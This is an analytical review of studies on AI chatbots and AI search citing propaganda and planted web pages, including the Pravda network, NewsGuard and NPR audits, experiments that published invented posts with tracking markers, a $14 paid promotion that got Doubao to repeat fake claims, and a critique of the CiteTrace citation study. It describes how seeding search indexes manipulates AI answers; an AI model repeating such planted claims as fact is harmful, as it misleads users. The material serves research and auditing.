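Languages with fewer speakers provide better evidence for data voids. Sadeghi describes tests by The Times of London and a Nordic disinformation observatory in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Reliable pages on a given Russian claim are probably scarcer in those languages than in English.

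But a data void doesn't rule out manipulation. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in a Russian strike. The Danish military says several of its employees share this common name but none is an F-16 instructor. Because the pilot didn't exist, a search for him probably found little at first except the false story, which multiple chatbots repeated. Researchers use the same weakness when they publish a fabricated concept to see whether AI answers cite it.

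Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose, but doubt that the Pravda network does. The network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and they think a deliberate attempt would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a fair argument against careful targeting but a weaker one against seeding in general, because a network that republishes material regardless of subject will also fill the gaps.

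In a data void, where no reliable page exists, the index can't be blamed for failing to rank one higher, although it could return nothing or attach a warning. Google already shows warning banners on some such searches, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest passing these warnings on to chatbots. The model still has to assess whether a lone doubtful page is credible, and in 30 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, it did not use the page to support the claim.

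### Why NewsGuard's rates are higher

Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from how the two groups worded their questions and counted the answers. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions. NewsGuard's regular audits use three kinds of prompt: an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard defends the last two by arguing that real users include partisans and propagandists. Including them is reasonable for measuring misuse, but the combined rate doesn't describe what a neutral user will see.

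*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 18% of them. The share rose with more slanted wording, from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. This rise doesn't show that the index favored Russian sources, because a slanted question can lead the model to write a slanted search query.

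Only two of the links went to the Pravda network. Most of the others went to outlets such as RT and Sputnik or to sites tied to Russian intelligence. Citing a state source isn't always a mistake. The Russian foreign ministry, for example, is a proper source for what the Russian government claims.

Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding rules, and that it counted some claims the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. Counting such answers raised the rate by about five percentage points in an earlier NewsGuard audit, which tested claims from another Russian operation whose 167 sites posed as local news outlets. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of the 570 answers (27%) repeated the falsehood outright, and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, which brings the total to 32%. If the March 2025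 audit had a similar mix, counting rules explain only a small part of the difference between the two studies.

NewsGuard adds that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, before many debunks exist, so repeating the test later should find fewer errors. Companies may also have reacted to its report. The Decoder says Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and turned to the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The change can't have been complete, because Copilot cited Pravda sites 28 times in the April test.

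Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims about the news on 35% of NewsGuard's test prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The Decoder links the rise to the addition of live search, but search can't account for all of it. In 2024, the chatbots refused 31% of the prompts, so about 26% of their answers were false. By 2025, they refused none. If the newly answered prompts had failed at the old rate of 26%, the end of refusals would explain about half of the rise. Whether a chatbot refuses depends on the model and its maker. The other half of the rise may come from polluted search results, though NewsGuard also tests different claims each time.

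NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). It also offers AI companies a data service called FAILSafe, which debunks false claims and tracks the sites behind them. High failure rates help sell both products. The counts may still be right, but results scored by someone else deserve more trust.

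### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a test in July 2026 and did its own scoring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex). They also collected the AI summaries that appear above the results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

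NPR checked whether each AI response opened with a correct answer or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A response that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and one that did only some counted as muddled. A page of search results failed if the only relevant links on it repeated the falsehood uncritically.

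| Group | Debunked the false story | Failed to challenge it at all |
|---|---|---|
| Six chatbots | About three-quarters of the time | Least often |
| First results page of four search engines | Not scored | More often than chatbots |
| AI summaries on three search engines | More than half the time, but less than chatbots | Most often |

The summaries varied a good deal. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

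Search pages and AI answers are judged by different standards, both lenient. One link to general background keeps a page of search results from failing, even if every link above it is propaganda, and an AI answer avoids complete failure if it includes one accurate caveat. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

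Yandex may also have made ordinary search look worse. It supplied a quarter of the results pages, and a Russian search engine could well do badly on stories spread by Russia. A comparison without Yandex would better reflect the search engines that most Western users and chatbots rely on.

Chatbots and AI summaries cited state-controlled or state-aligned media at roughly the same rate as ordinary search results. The chatbots' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from what the model writes about its sources. For example, when the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

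Bad sources may still have made some answers worse, since Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk the story than in those that succeeded. That doesn't prove the sites misled it, because a poorly covered story is likely to be harder to debunk and to have more propaganda in its search results.

### Search results as a baseline for the index

If an ordinary search returns good links but a chatbot using the same index still repeats the falsehood, the model is more likely to be at fault. If every relevant link is bad, the index or a data void is the more likely cause.

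This reasoning works best for AI summaries, which draw on the search engine they appear in. Since they failed more often than the ordinary results, the models that write them are probably partly at fault. But the summaries and the results pages don't cover exactly the same searches, because Google can run several related searches to write a summary, and Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

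Search engine results are a weaker baseline for chatbots, because a chatbot may skip the search, reword the question or use another company's index. NPR compared the chatbots as a group with the search engines as a group. That comparison shows which kind of product serves users better, but it can't separate the effect of Gemini's model from that of Google's index, or the effect of Copilot's model from that of Bing's index.

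An auditor who finds none of the suspect sites in Google's results could easily misjudge whether ChatGPT's model or its search index is at fault. In October 2026, NPR put 37 questions about congressional races to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that 19 of ChatGPT's answers cited a network of sites promoting mostly Democratic candidates. In 17 of those answers, the cited site posed as a local news outlet. Gemini cited none of the sites, and none appeared on Google's first page of results.

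Google's results are weak evidence of what ChatGPT's search returned, so they don't show that the index was fine and ChatGPT's model chose badly. They had also changed, and this baseline would have looked worse if NPR had run its test a few weeks earlier. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that at least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page in early October, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google said it had found a policy violation and acted.

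Google also says that its AI features are built on its search ranking, so removing the sites from search results may have kept Gemini from retrieving them too. If so, Gemini's clean record would reflect a better index more than a better model. However, Gemini also declined to answer seven of the questions, and NPR asked each question only once.

The case is a clear example of web seeding, whoever was behind it. All the sites in the network went online on September 15, about five weeks before the test. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have learned about them in training, so it almost certainly found them through search. Data voids probably helped. When NPR asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan, who get little news coverage, ChatGPT cited one of the network's sites every time.

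NewsGuard had found a similar problem a month earlier in an audit its analysts described in Politico. They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 partisan sites posing as local news had recently covered. According to the results quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers cited at least one such site, ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. The rate for election questions in general is probably lower, because these questions were drawn from the sites' coverage.

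Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts thought the gap had more to do with how often the left-leaning sites published than with any bias in the chatbots. If so, the gap comes from the supply of pages. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a site it cited was partisan. This lack of warnings is easier to trace to the model or the program around it, because they write the answer and can describe its sources.

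## Test posts followed from publication to citation

An auditor who finds a bad page in an answer has to reconstruct how it got there, but researchers who publish the page themselves know what it says and when it went online, so they can track it from the start. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, published posts on harmless invented topics and tracked them on ten AI search platforms: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese products. Eight of the ten platforms cited posts about a made-up concept within seven days.

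The publishing site and the search index largely determine whether a new post appears in an answer. If the answer repeats the post's claims without a second source, the model is also partly at fault.

### Which sites the platforms cite

Before publishing anything, the researchers put 120 questions to each platform in March 2026, in Chinese and English, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 most-cited domains received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, with the other platforms in between. Grok supplied 36% of all citations, so the totals reflect Grok more than any other platform.

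The platforms cite different sites. Two platforms typically shared only about seven of their top 20 domains. Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the share those sites received elsewhere. Its top source was Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing site, which none of the other nine platforms cited. Nine different models are unlikely to have passed over the same site every time, so their indexes probably omit it or rank it very low.

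On average, 12.7 of an AI platform's top 20 cited domains accepted posts from ordinary users. The cited pages on those domains may still come from other sources, as when a YouTube video was posted by a national broadcaster. The researchers also tried to open accounts and publish harmless text on 22 sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. They picked those 22 because AI platforms cite them often or widely, so the result doesn't describe cited sites in general.

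The share of such sources also depends on the subject. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) asked three models about political parties. Sites where users or owners publish freely made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties and 19.9% on Japanese ones. They made up only 7.2% of the OpenAI model's citations on Japanese parties. The parties' own websites supplied more than 60% of all three models' citations in Japan, which left less room for other sources.

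### Why a marker is better evidence than a link

A marker is a detail that the researchers invent and put in a post, such as a fictitious institute, a report number or an exact percentage. Suppose a post claims that an imaginary device reduces typing errors by 47.3%. If an answer links to the post, the platform found it, but the answer's text may still come from other pages or from the model's memory. If the answer gives the figure 47.3%, and no answer did before the post appeared, the figure almost certainly came from the post or a copy of it. A marker can also show that a post influenced an answer that doesn't link to it.

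The earlier answers are the control. For an invented topic t, Liu and colleagues calculated how many platforms already had something to say about it:

PKD(t) = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ(t)

PKD stands for prior knowledge density. N is the number of platforms, and Sᵢ(t) is 1 if platform i gave a substantive answer before publication and 0 if it didn't. For real topics, the researchers checked the answers for the markers instead. They required a score below 0.05. With ten platforms, the score changes in steps of 0.1, so a topic passed only if no platform gave a substantive answer or, for real topics, used a marker. They also checked that the markers were absent from ordinary web search.

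The markers for the invented concept include its name, which is a weak marker because an answer could repeat it from the question. The researchers probably didn't count the name alone, because Perplexity cited the posts in 37.1% of its answers and still had a marker rate of zero. It almost certainly named the concept in some of those answers.

### From post to answer

The main experiment, in April 2026, used 27 articles about three topics: an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. Over seven days, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained a marker. These rates include the days before a platform had found any of the articles. In the table, counting starts on the day a platform first cited an article on the topic, and platforms that never did are left out.

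| Topic | Answers | Cited a post | Contained a marker | Chance of a marker once a post was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 205 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 32% to 51% |
| Invented keyboard | 85 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 5% to 13% |
| Real debate | 85 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 4% to 19% |

The last column doesn't come from the study, but its rates set limits on the answer. Let m be the share of answers with a marker, r the share for which the index returned a post, and u the chance that an answer repeats a marker once it has one. Then m = r·u. Outsiders can't see r, but it can't be more than 100%. It also can't be less than the citation rate c, provided that platforms cite only pages they retrieved. This gives:

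m ≤ u ≤ m/c

Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had the highest marker rate for the invented concept, at 65.7% (23 of 35 answers). For the keyboard, it cited a post in nine of 35 answers and repeated a marker in one. On the same platform in the same week, u was therefore at least 66% for the concept and at most 11% for the keyboard. Differences in retrieval can't explain that gap. The model probably had little else to write about the concept, whereas it could also write about real keyboards. The percentages are rough because each set of 35 answers comes from five questions repeated daily.

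The researchers also tried ten more invented topics, including a snack shop and a photography project. Nine produced at least one citation or marker, and 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a post. The exception was a storage box whose name the platforms seem to have misread or rewritten. The index may have held the posts about the box but never received a query that matched them.

Timing is more informative about the index. Platforms that cited the concept took from 24 hours to more than five days to do so. A model writes its answer in seconds or minutes, so most of a five-day wait must come from finding, storing and ranking the page. The researchers deleted every article after the eleventh day, but Doubao kept citing the deleted concept articles until the test ended four days later, probably because its index was out of date.

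In another test, researchers wrote five pairs of travel articles, matched in structure, length and timing. They put one of each pair on a site that AI platforms cite often and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. On a self-hosted blog, 40 articles drew no citations within a week. The site evidently matters a great deal, but the test doesn't show why. The index may collect and rank pages from some sites sooner, or the model may choose familiar addresses from the results.

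### Being cited and shaping the answer

A page can appear among an answer's links and contribute almost nothing to the text. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, call the choice of a page selection and its contribution to the answer absorption. They estimate absorption with an influence score between 0 and 1:

influence = 0.20·min(n/3, 1) + 0.15·(1 − f) + 0.20·p + 0.25·v + 0.20·g

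Here n is the number of times the answer refers to the page, and f is how far into the answer the first reference comes. The variable p is the share of the answer's paragraphs that the page covers, v measures similarity of vocabulary, and g measures shared phrases of two or three words.

| Platform | Pages cited per question | Average influence per page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.88 | 0.271 |
| Google | 12.06 | 0.058 |
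| Perplexity | 16.35 | 0.065 |

ChatGPT leads partly because it cites fewer pages, and each page tends to contribute more when an answer cites fewer of them. If this explained the whole lead, multiplying the two columns would give about the same result for each platform. It gives 1.9 for ChatGPT, 1.1 for Perplexity and 0.7 for Google, so ChatGPT does seem to stay closer to the pages it cites. But the score also depends on where the links appear. A page that an answer cites three times, beginning at the very start, gets 0.35 from its links alone, before any comparison of the text.

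Shared wording isn't proof of influence either, because an answer and a page may both state a fact that appears on hundreds of other pages. An invented figure, used as a marker, avoids this problem. Perplexity repeated no markers in the main experiment, which fits its low influence score. ChatGPT repeated a marker in only two of 20 answers, which doesn't fit its high score, but 20 answers are too few to be conclusive.

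Mochizuki and colleagues also found that pages from sites that are easy to post to tended to match the answers less closely than official pages did. Citation counts therefore probably overstate how much these sites affect what users read.

To measure u directly, a researcher has to know when the page was retrieved. Researchers at Cornell Tech did this in a simulation with three open-source research agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, a planted recommendation reached the finished report in 38% to 51% of the sessions that retrieved the altered page. That range is close to the one for the invented concept, but the agents and tasks were so different that the agreement may be a coincidence.

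### Paid promotion

Companies already sell this kind of influence as generative engine optimization (GEO). Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as making a company's website easier for AI search to use. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, and between three and six of them advertised posting across several sites, depending on which of the paper's two counts is right.

The researchers paid one provider $14 to promote a fictitious imaging technique. The provider delivered 13 public posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. The markers had been absent from all ten platforms before the purchase, so the answer is clearly connected to the payment. This single success doesn't show how often such purchases work, because a service that works only one time in five could easily have produced it.

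The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV ran a similar test for a consumer-rights program in March 2026, using promotion software to publicize a smart wristband that didn't exist. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that a chatbot recommended it for its "black hole-level battery life". No real product has such a feature, so the phrase works as an accidental marker. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that one chatbot recommended the wristband within hours and several platforms did so three days later. The chatbots almost certainly found the pages through search, because a few hours is far too short to retrain and release a model, although news reports called this "data poisoning".

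An industry figure told Beijing Youth Daily, in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), that promoters ask a chatbot about a brand before and after their work and treat a new mention as proof of delivery. This test is much weaker than a marker test because a real brand already has its own pages and chatbots' answers change from day to day, so the brand might have appeared anyway.

### Who is at fault for an invented claim

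The publishing site is responsible for letting the post appear, and whoever runs the index is responsible for storing it and ranking it high enough to reach the model. Google treats part of the problem as its own, and its spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, according to Search Engine Journal. Google began enforcing those rules with a spam update in June. But the index may still have ranked the posts correctly, because they are the best match available for an invented subject.

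The model is at fault when it presents the claim as established instead of saying that it found only a few recent posts by unknown users and no independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues' marker rate doesn't show how often models gave such a warning, because an answer that repeats a figure and calls it unverified counts the same as one that states it as fact. Rating the answers for warnings would have made the results much more informative about the models.

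The test is easier on invented topics because they are data voids, where a post has no real coverage to compete with. The much lower marker rates for the keyboard and the programming debate suggest that false claims are less likely to appear in answers when real coverage exists. Liu and colleagues don't claim that a publisher can reliably control an arbitrary answer.

A journalist's experiment also fails to separate the model's role from the search index's. Thomas Germain of the BBC wrote on his own website that he was a champion hot-dog eater. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* found no sign of earlier search interest in the subject. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within a day, but Claude didn't. Claude's model may have treated the page as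 unreliable, or its search may never have returned it.

It is also unclear why DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen cited no posts about the concept that Liu and colleagues invented. Qwen cited posts on the other two topics on the first day, so its index was collecting from at least some of the sites. The query, the ranking or the model's choice of sources could explain why it cited none about the concept. DeepSeek cited no posts on any topic, which could have the same causes or could mean that its index never stored them.

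## Ten models from five providers compared

Planted posts can show how one page reaches an answer, but not how good a product's citations are on ordinary questions. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verified Misguidance* by scoring 761,495 citations from ten models sold by five companies. They counted 30.6% of the citations as fidelity failures and 27.1% as suitability failures.

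They also report that the provider (the company that sells the model together with its search) explains 88% to 96% of the variance in citation quality, which they take as a sign that search infrastructure matters more than the model. The providers differ, especially in the kinds of page they cite. But a provider controls much more than an index, and the largest difference in fidelity probably comes from how the researchers collected Claude's citations.

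### Questions and scores

The dataset, CiteTrace, starts from 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers chose communities where answering well takes expertise and companies have a reason to slant the answers, so the failure rates may be higher than for everyday searches.

Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, the researchers sent the title of each post to two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They briefly instructed the models to search and to answer accurately, without asking for any number or kind of sources. The answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers fetched as many of the cited pages as they could and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to give each citation three scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

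The first score compares what the user wants with what the page is for. When the user wants a fact, a page that promotes a product gets 1 and a neutral reference page gets 5. Only 5.1% of citations failed on this measure.

For suitability, the judge sorts the page by subject and type of publisher, and a fixed table supplies the score. These are four of its ten rows:

| Subject of the page | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
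|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

This score depends only on the page, so it can miss the mistake it is meant to catch. If a model cites a cooking blog to support a medical answer, the judge will probably class the page as an everyday blog and give it a 4.

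Some of the results also follow from the table itself. Pages about everyday life, shopping or social and professional matters make up 21% of the citations, and they can't fail because their lowest possible score is 3. Seo and colleagues report that pages on health, law and finance fail nearly twice as often as the rest, 38.3% against 21.1%. Without the pages that can't fail, the 21.1% rises to about 31%. The overall failure rate of 27.1% also depends heavily on the pass mark, since a third of all citations scored exactly 3. Moving the mark by one point would change the failure rate to 5.6% or 60.4%.

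The judge scores fidelity from 1 to 5 by comparing the text of the citation with the text of the page. A fully supported claim gets a 5, an overstated claim a 4, and a claim that the page contradicts a 3. A claim taken from a context that the page doesn't address gets a 2, and a claim missing from the page gets a 1, which the researchers call "fabricated". A 3 counts as a pass, so contradicted claims pass, although they made up only 1.1% of the total. Counting every score below 5 as a failure would raise the failure rate from 30.6% to 38.8%.

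A claim labeled "fabricated" can also be correct. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die and cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge gave the citation a 1 because the figure isn't on the page. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, from which a reader can calculate the 99.4%.

### The check against human raters

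Three people labeled 200 examples for each kind of judgment. The judge agreed with the majority of them in 90.5% of cases on fidelity, 83.5% on the page's subject, and 83.0% on the type of publisher. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the five tasks. These are good results, especially because the fidelity sample contained extra examples of the rarer, harder categories.

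The suitability score depends on two labels, so it is less certain than either one. If the errors were independent, the judge would get both labels right about 69% of the time, although a wrong label often leads to the same score as the right one. The researchers also asked 100 experts to rate the suitability table. No score differed from the experts' consensus by two points or more, but a one-point difference can still turn a pass into a failure.

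### Results for the ten models

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Cites official pages | Cites blogs or social media | Scored citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 6.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.7% | 8.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% | 9.0 |
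| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% | 12.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 11.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% | 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 5.3 |

GPT-5 mostly cites official and research pages but often attaches claims that the judge can't find on them. Claude Haiku cites far more blogs and seems to reproduce them faithfully. The difference in suitability is probably real, because it depends only on which pages the models cite, but the difference in fidelity is doubtful.

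### What the judge read for Claude

For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers gave the judge the last two sentences of the answer before each citation marker. For Anthropic, they used the cited_text field, which they describe as part of the answer. But Anthropic defines this field as up to 150 characters of the cited content, so it contains text from the cited page rather than the answer.

An example from Anthropic's developer guide shows the difference. The answer says that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The cited text is the opening of the Wikipedia article, which describes Shannon as a mathematician and engineer. If the answer had said he was born in Chicago, the cited text could have stayed the same, and the judge would still have found it on the page.

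One of Seo and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. They praise Haiku for accurately citing a fitness company's blog on exercising after giving blood. The "sentence" that the judge scored matches the blog almost word for word, including its aside that dizziness is "a recipe for injury". Anthropic's *Citations* describes a similar design for developer-supplied documents. The system divides each document into sentences, and Claude cites those sentences.

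Claude's failure rate of 12% to 13% therefore probably measures how often the judge could not match a passage to the page it came from. The page may have changed, the researchers' program may have missed part of it, or the judge may have made a mistake. The same errors presumably affect the other models, so some of the failures recorded for them are probably false too. The human check would not reveal the problem if the raters read the same text as the judge.

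For the three providers with markers, the collection method may make fidelity look worse than it is. Its two-sentence window can include a claim that belongs to a different citation, and a judge that takes this as the main claim won't find it on the cited page. The extra text can only add claims that the page doesn't support, so it is likely to raise the failure rate. Seo and colleagues nevertheless call the window conservative because it won't miss the claim that the citation supports.

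### Do faithful models cite worse pages?

Seo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that report their sources faithfully tend to choose unsuitable ones. Across the five providers, the correlation between the rates of unfaithful reporting and unsuitable source choice is about −0.72. With so few providers, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in six. One end of the pattern also comes from Claude, whose fidelity scores are doubtful.

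Nothing in the results suggests that a provider has to accept less suitable pages to improve fidelity. The fidelity failure rate of Perplexity's reasoning model was 16 points lower than that of its ordinary model, while its suitability failure rate was only 1.5 points higher. GPT-5 had lower rates of both kinds of failure than GPT-5 mini.

Seo and colleagues also claim that the three kinds of failure are independent of one another, which is hard to square with a trade-off. Their evidence is that 0.42% of citations failed on all three scores, exactly the product of the three failure rates:

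0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271 ≈ 0.0042

This match doesn't prove independence, because links between pairs of failures can cancel out, and the paper's other figures show that they do. In the paper, 22.2% of citations failed only on fidelity, 19.8% only on suitability and 2.2% only on fit to the question. These figures and the overall rates determine how often each pair of failures occurred in the same citation.

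| Failures in the same citation | Expected if independent | Implied by the paper's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity and suitability | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Fidelity and fit | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Suitability and fit | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| All three | 0.42% | 0.42% |

About 24% of citations to unsuitable pages failed on fidelity, compared with 33% of citations to suitable ones. Differences between the models explain only part of this gap. If suitability and fidelity were independent within each model, about 7.8% of citations would fail on both, but only 6.6% did. Perhaps a blog post that answers the question in plain sentences is easier to repeat accurately than an official table from which the model has to infer the answer.

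### What the 88% to 96% measures

The share of variance explained by a grouping is the part of the total variation that lies between the groups. Seo and colleagues calculate it from two sums:

share = B / (B + W)

B measures how far the providers' averages are from the overall average, and W measures how far each model's average is from its provider's. Both use squared distances and give more weight to models with more citations. For fidelity, B is 152,431 and W is 20,222, so B's share of the total is 88.3%.

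These sums cover only the differences between averages. The much larger differences among citations from the same model are missing. The paper gives the standard deviation of the fidelity scores as 1.73, which implies a total variation of about 2.28 million:

761,495 × 1.73² ≈ 2,280,000

Against this total, the provider explains about 6.7% of the variation in fidelity.

| Score | Provider's share of the differences between model averages | Provider's share of the variation among all citations |
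|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 88.3% | 6.7% |
| Suitability | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Fit to the question | 96.5% | 0.3% |

The paper's own measure of how much the choice of model matters is similarly small, at 8.7%, 4.1% and 0.3%. Knowing the provider therefore does little to explain why a particular citation failed. The provider explains 96.5% of the difference in fit to the question, but that difference is so small that it hardly matters.

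Even the first column is less impressive than it looks. Ten averages leave nine independent differences, and four of those lie between the five providers. If someone sorted the ten models into five pairs at random, the provider would still explain 4/9 of the variance on average, or 44%. The F statistic allows for this by dividing each part by its number of independent differences:

F = (0.883 / 4) / (0.117 / 5) ≈ 9.4

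If the providers didn't differ, F would usually be close to 1, and a value of 9.4 or more would turn up about 1.5% of the time. For suitability, F is about 31, and a value at least that high would turn up about 0.1% of the time. These probabilities are approximate because they treat the ten averages as equally reliable, but chance is unlikely to explain either result.

Claude's fidelity scores are a more serious problem. Without Anthropic, provider explains about 75% of the variation in fidelity failure rates among the other eight models, compared with 43% expected by chance. F falls to about 4, and random differences would produce a value at least that high about one time in nine. The evidence that providers differ in fidelity is therefore weak, but the evidence that they differ in suitability remains strong.

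The choice of models also favors a high provider's share. Each company's two models were related and sold at the same time, so they were likely to behave alike. Less similar models from one company would probably have lowered the provider's share, even if no search index had changed.

### Why the provider is not the index

Seo and colleagues attribute the differences between providers mainly to the search backends, but they write in an appendix that their data can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of generation. They are right in the appendix, because providers differ in more than their search index.

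Each company trains its models to search and cite in its own way, and may add hidden instructions when search is on. For example, C# Corner's *Web Search Now Available on the Anthropic API* explains that Claude can run several searches in a row and use the first results to improve later queries, which changes the pages it receives. Citation format also varies by provider and probably affected this study's fidelity scores directly.

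These features can change while the index stays the same. The researchers used a March 2025 version of Anthropic's search tool, which lacked the code filter that Claude has had since February 2026.

Comparing two models from the same provider reveals more about the model's role, assuming both use the same index. GPT-5 mini's suitability failure rate was 14.2%, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5, and it cited blogs more than twice as often. The two models may have written different queries or chosen differently among the results. Either way, the model considerably influences which pages an answer cites, although Seo and colleagues conclude that source selection is largely outside the model's control.

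The Perplexity pair is the best evidence that the model affects fidelity. Fidelity failures fell from 34.1% for Sonar to 18.0% for Sonar Reasoning Pro, while suitability failures barely changed, from 30.0% to 31.5%. One would expect this pattern if the two models received similar pages and the reasoning model used them more carefully.

But reasoning may not be the cause. The reasoning version of Grok did slightly worse on fidelity than the ordinary one, at 42.6% against 40.5%. Perplexity's two models also write differently. The researchers discarded about 9% of Sonar's fetched citations because the text was code or part of a table, compared with 0.3% for the reasoning model. The two-sentence method may work better on the reasoning model's prose. That model also gave about half as many citations as Sonar, and it may have left out the ones with the weakest support.

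Outsiders can't give these commercial products identical search results, but they could also score the search results that an answer didn't cite, where the provider reveals them. If GPT-5's search results contained as many blogs as its rivals' did, the model would be the reason for its low suitability failure rate.

### Answers with at least one failure

In 96% of answers from Grok's reasoning model, at least one citation failed on at least one of the three scores. The lowest rate was 71.3%, for Claude Haiku. Seo and colleagues warn that up to 96% of users meet at least one misleading citation, but that figure is a share of answers, not users.

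These rates are lower than they would be if citations failed independently. Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 scored citations per answer, and 13.1% of its citations failed on fidelity. With independent failures, about 83% of its answers would contain at least one fidelity failure, but the researchers found failures in 62.9%.

One reason may be that failures cluster in the same answers, so a given number of failures affects a smaller share of answers. Clustering would also suggest a cause that affects a whole answer, such as a poor set of search results or a page that the answer cites several times.

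The number of citations also varies between answers. Suppose half of Sonnet's answers had 4 citations and half had 21. If failures were independent, 43% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones would contain at least one failure, or 69% overall. Variation in citation counts could explain much of the gap without any clustering.

Unscored pages can't explain this gap, because the 12.7 citations and the 62.9% both cover only scored pages. But the observed rate is an incomplete measure of what readers see, because about 19% of Sonnet's citations received no score and some of those may also have failed. Across all ten models, the response-level rates exclude about 17,000 answers that had citations but none the researchers could score.

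### Missing pages and a single judge

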